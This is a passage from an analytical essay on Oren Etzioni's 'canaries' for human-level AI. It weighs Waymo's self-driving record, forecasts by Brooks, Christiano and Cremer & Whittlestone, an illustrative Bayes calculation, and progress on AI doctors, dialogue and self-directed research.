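There is too little evidence on rates to settle this. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers improperly pass school buses before it decided on the recall, but the recall report contains no figures. The 12 citations came within about seven weeks, which is a rate of roughly three a year for every 100 cars. That understates the number of violations, since many go unpunished. A fair comparison would also need the number of stopped buses that Waymo's cars and human drivers each encountered. Crash statistics are little help. These errors seldom end in a crash, so a car can be much safer than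 the average driver and still break certain rules more often.

Waymo's errors do differ from human ones in how they spread and how people correct them. A driver who passes a school bus is often distracted or impatient, and others on the same street may be neither. When Waymo released faulty software, the same error could appear in about 3,000 cars. A good update should remove an error from the whole fleet just as quickly, an advantage no group of human drivers has. But Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes again after a recall, and NHTSA suspects that the school-bus fix was inadequate. Once told what a stop arm or a closed lane means, a competent human driver can usually apply the rule on an unfamiliar road. Waymo's engineers have had to revise the software repeatedly to get the same result, and they have not yet succeeded on freeways.

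## What the answer means for Etzioni's timeline argument

Waymo's engineers have had to correct how their cars handle stop arms and closed lanes one recall at a time, which makes it harder to say what success at driving would reveal about AI in general. Etzioni thought it would reveal a lot, telling Etchemendy in the Stanford HAI interview that if the canaries fell, it would mean that AI was "a lot closer than we thought".

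One objection is that the cars may have succeeded the way AlphaGo did, through years of human work on a single task. Another is that driving was always a poor indicator, regardless of how the engineers approached it.

### How Waymo built its system

Waymo started work before deep learning dominated AI. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), it first relied on many specialised models, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for detecting when a light turned green. Waymo gradually moved to fewer, larger models. It still uses detailed maps and combines cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

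Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the newer design. One component merges the data from all the sensors so that the car can react quickly. Another is a vision-language model, which handles images and text. Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, then tuned it on driving data to deal with rare and strange scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, this model can prompt the car to turn around or take another route, even if the lanes are physically clear. A third component uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and to propose a path. Separate software checks the path before the car follows it.

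The full-size models are too big to run in a car, so Waymo uses them to train smaller ones that do the driving. It also adapts the same underlying model to simulate traffic and to evaluate the cars' behaviour. When the evaluation model flags poor driving on real trips, Waymo generates better alternatives as training data and tests the result in the simulator.

Much of this resembles Etzioni's account of Go. Engineers chose the sensors, divided up the problem and designed the checks. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that "pure end-to-end systems", in which one neural network turns raw sensor data into steering commands, did not meet the company's safety standard. Waymo has a commercial interest in saying so, because rivals such as Tesla and Wayve are betting on that approach. But Etzioni once took a similar view of self-driving cars. In an earlier talk, reported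 by MIT Technology Review, he described AI systems as "savants" and said that 99 percent of machine learning was human work. The report named self-driving cars alongside AlphaGo as impressive but narrow achievements.

The timing also suggests that general-purpose AI was not essential. Waymo's injury-crash rate was already far below the human rate by October 2023, before Google released the first version of Gemini that December.

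General-purpose models may matter more for the situations that the cars still handle badly. Waymo uses a model with broad knowledge of the world to deal with the burning vehicle, which is the kind of scene that the independence reading is about. If such models enabled cars to handle unfamiliar scenes as well as people do, that would be much stronger evidence about human-level AI than a low crash rate in mapped cities.

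### Whether driving was ever a good canary

The roboticist Rodney Brooks drew conclusions about human-level AI from self-driving cars a year before Etzioni did. Brooks (2019), in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, argued that human-level AI could not arrive before self-driving cars, because an AI with human-level abilities could certainly drive, and driving did not require human-level intelligence. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving car project, expected driverless cars to join the roads slowly over 30 to 50 years. Brooks concluded that human-level AI was at least that far away.

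Etzioni's argument implies that human-level AI must be late as long as self-driving cars are late, but the cars' arrival only removes that reason to expect a delay. It doesn't show when human-level AI will arrive. Brooks called driving "a very low bound" on human-level intelligence, so he could accept that the cars have arrived and still expect human-level AI in 2300, the year he was then giving in his talks.

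Brooks's date for the cars was also questionable. A reader pointed out that Urmson expected small deployments within five years but thought they would take decades to spread. The time it takes to replace a country's cars is a poor guide to when AI will be able to drive one. Brooks replied that he meant true Level 5, and that early services would cover limited areas where a confused car could stop. His argument still holds if the test is range, because no car has reached Level 5, but if the test is crash rate, driving no longer gives any reason to expect a delay.

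In *Self-driving car bets* (2023), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano questioned whether driving should come first. In 2016 he had bet at even odds that people would be able to hail self-driving cars in 10 US cities by July 2023, and he lost. His new median estimate for 10 large cities was about two and a half years later. Waymo reached 10 cities between February and September 2026, slightly later than he estimated.

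Christiano wrote that driving could be as hard for AI as engineering or science, or harder, though people sometimes expect AI to master it many years before software engineering. Evolution made humans excellent at perceiving the world and reacting quickly, which sets a high bar for a machine. Driving also depends unusually heavily on handling rare situations without failing, while a software engineer can run tests and check the work. A commenter added that a car's model has to run on a small, low-power chip, which limits its size. If Christiano is right, AI could transform science or the economy before it could drive everywhere, and the driving canary would come too late to serve as a warning.

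The most systematic work on the question took its inspiration from Etzioni's essay. Cremer and Whittlestone, in *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), proposed a method for choosing canaries:

1. Ask experts from many fields what AI cannot yet do, and turn each limitation into a milestone.
2. Draw a graph with an arrow from each milestone to every other milestone it would help AI reach.
3. Choose the milestones with the most outgoing arrows, because progress on them should lead to progress in many other areas.

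In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) list 34 milestones from their interviews with 25 experts, and driving is not among them. Two stood out as canaries: forming abstract, symbol-like representations, and storing knowledge in a form that AI can reuse and revise. They also added the ability to reason about things that are not visible in a scene, such as intentions. They drew the paper's graph themselves, without a panel of experts, and offered it as an illustration.

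Driving is a weak canary by this method, because it is an application that draws on many abilities and a car that can drive does not obviously help anyone build an AI scientist. Some of those abilities would be more informative. One of the 34 milestones is object permanence, which means representing things as still there when they are out of sight. Waymo's November recall over traffic officers suggests that its cars did not do this reliably.

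### How much the estimate should change

Much of this disagreement comes down to one question: if human-level AI were still far off, how likely is it that cars would have learned to drive by now anyway? Bayes' rule gives the effect of the answer:

P(near | fall) = P(fall | near) × P(near) ÷ [P(fall | near) × P(near) + P(fall | far) × P(far)]

Here "near" could mean that human-level AI will arrive within ten years, and "far" that it will take longer. The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose someone starts with a 20% probability that it is near, and thinks that in that case there was a 90% chance that the driving canary would have fallen by now. If there was only a 30% chance of a fall with human-level AI far off, the fall raises the estimate to 43%:

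(0.9 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.18 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 43%

If specialised engineering had a 75% chance of succeeding anyway, the estimate rises only to 23%. The table also shows what the same person should think if the canary is still alive.

| Chance of a fall if human-level AI is far off | Estimate if the canary has fallen | Estimate if it is still alive |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 43% | 3% |
| 75% | 23% | 9% |

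In both rows, the absence of self-driving cars suggests that human-level AI is further off, and their arrival suggests that it is closer. This must be so because the two possible estimates, weighted by how likely each outcome was, average to the original 20%. Etzioni therefore cannot count the absence of self-driving cars as evidence and then treat their arrival as irrelevant.

But the two effects can differ in size. In the second row, a living canary cuts the estimate by more than half, while a fallen one adds only three percentage points. This row is close to Brooks's position, and it fits Waymo's history better than the first row does, because the company achieved its low crash rate largely through specialised engineering.

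One can apply Bayes' rule to Waymo's record without deciding whether the canary has fallen. Its cars drive far more safely than people in certain mapped cities, with occasional human advice and currently without freeways. That could easily have happened with human-level AI still decades away, so it justifies only a small change to estimates of when such AI will arrive. Cars that could cope with any road and any surprise would justify a larger change.

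### Whether there would be ample time

Etzioni's promise of "ample time" does not follow from the canaries. In *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know..."*, the LessWrong critic agreed that human-level AI would be close once machines could formulate their own learning problems or do a doctor's whole job, but saw this as a reason to start preparing earlier, because the work might take many years. The critic compared Etzioni's position to cutting the budget of the US Centers for Disease Control because a local epidemic will always give warning of a pandemic. The critic also thought it naive to expect off-switches and red lines to be enough.

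After the canary falls, there will be ample time only if preparing takes less time than reaching human-level AI. Etzioni doesn't estimate how long either will take. Waiting for the canary is safe only if he can be confident about both, since even a modest chance of having too little time would be a reason to start early. A commenter on the critic's post pointed out that some preparation is useful only if it is done well in advance, such as working out which lines of research are likely to lead to AI that people can use safely.

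Choosing better canaries may not give people more time to prepare. Cremer and Whittlestone warn that reaching a canary milestone could lead to "very rapid progress" on the ones that follow. Their method favours milestones that unlock many others, so the most informative canaries may also leave the least time.

The problem with driving is instead that nobody can say when the warning came. On the crash-rate reading, the canary had arguably fallen by October 2023, so three years of the "ample time" have already passed, but on the range reading that time has not begun.

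Forecasts of human-level AI differ too much to show how much time is left. In 2019 Brooks cited a survey from a book by Martin Ford, in which 18 people gave an average date of about 2099. Ray Kurzweil said 2029. In 2023 Christiano gave a 30% chance of "transformative AI" by July 2033, meaning systems with as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert. He added that the researchers in the field he most respected thought 30% was too low. July 2033 is now less than seven years away. All these forecasts predate the AI agents of 2025 and 2026.

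Englander was more hopeful in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, suggesting that anyone who deploys fully self-driving cars and AI doctors will have had to solve limited versions of AI safety. Waymo's separate check on each proposed path is one such solution. But Englander left open whether these solutions would work for human-level AI. Waymo can check a path against the positions of lanes and objects, but there is no comparably simple check for a business strategy or a research plan.

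### The other three canaries

Etzioni's other canaries are closer to the general-purpose AI of 2026, and there has been major progress on all of them.

Some of the evidence on learning problems comes from AI research. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write programs, tests them automatically and builds on the best ones. DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had sped up part of the training of Gemini, the model it runs on, and cut overall training time by 1%.

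On AI doctors, Microsoft reported in June 2025 that its system MAI-DxO had correctly diagnosed up to 85.5% of a set of hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* by asking questions and ordering tests. Physicians who worked the same way averaged about 20%, but they could not use reference materials.

Etzioni supplied some of the evidence on dialogue himself. In 2020 he told Alexa that his trophy was too large for his carry-on bag and asked what to do, and Alexa had no answer. By the end of 2023 he was describing AI tools to GeekWire as something "you can talk to about anything".

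| Canary | What AI can do | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Formulating learning problems | Devise and test better solutions to known problems in AI research | Evidence that it can choose worthwhile problems without people |
| AI doctor | Outperform unaided physicians at diagnosing hard published cases | Evidence across a doctor's whole job, with real patients |
| Substantive dialogue | Discuss almost any topic at length | Little, by Etzioni's 2020 standard |

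The dialogue canary has fallen. The AI doctor is roughly where self-driving cars were some years ago, with excellent results on part of the job. The learning-problem canary is harder to judge, because people still chose AlphaEvolve's problems and decided how to score its answers. But the LessWrong critic, who was far more worried about AI than Etzioni, guessed in 2020 that machines would probably not formulate their own learning problems within ten years. Six years later, they can already do some of the work that comes after someone has chosen the problem.

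These canaries now matter more than driving. AI that can choose and solve its own research problems could speed up progress on everything else, which is what Cremer and Whittlestone look for in a canary. Etchemendy told Etzioni that this canary was "the very best one" on his list. Dialogue matters because Etzioni's case for a distant date relied on the claim that engineers had to build each AI system separately for a narrow task, but a single chatbot can now discuss law, write software and explain a medical scan.

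The three warnings overlap, though, because similar general-purpose models are behind the progress on all of them. Applying Bayes' rule to each warning as if it were independent would count some of the same evidence more than once.

### Etzioni's views since 2023

Etzioni told GeekWire at the end of 2023 that "AI used to be narrow" and that the biggest surprise was the emergence of general tools. He did not think anyone in the field had anticipated how quickly they would emerge. This removes much of the support for his first premise, that human-level AI was decades away.

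By 2026 Etzioni was stressing a different obstacle, reliability. He told GeekWire that an AI agent might save an hour and a half of work on one request and produce garbage on a nearly identical one. "We haven't achieved artificial reliability," he said, and he thought it was "still a ways off". He also rejected a claim by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, that people were witnessing the birth of a new digital species.

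If reliability is now the main obstacle, Waymo's record matters in a way Etzioni's essay did not anticipate. Waymo took more than 15 years to make its cars highly reliable at one task. If every other job took as much engineering, human-level AI could still be a long way off. Christiano warns against that inference, because few jobs depend as much as driving does on split-second decisions that nobody can check.

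Etzioni now supports some precautions without waiting for a canary to fall. In *Where I agree with AI 'doomer' Max Tegmark*, Etzioni (2026) reports that he and Tegmark agreed that AI systems should get only the access they need. He does not appear to have said publicly since October 2020 whether any of his canaries has fallen.
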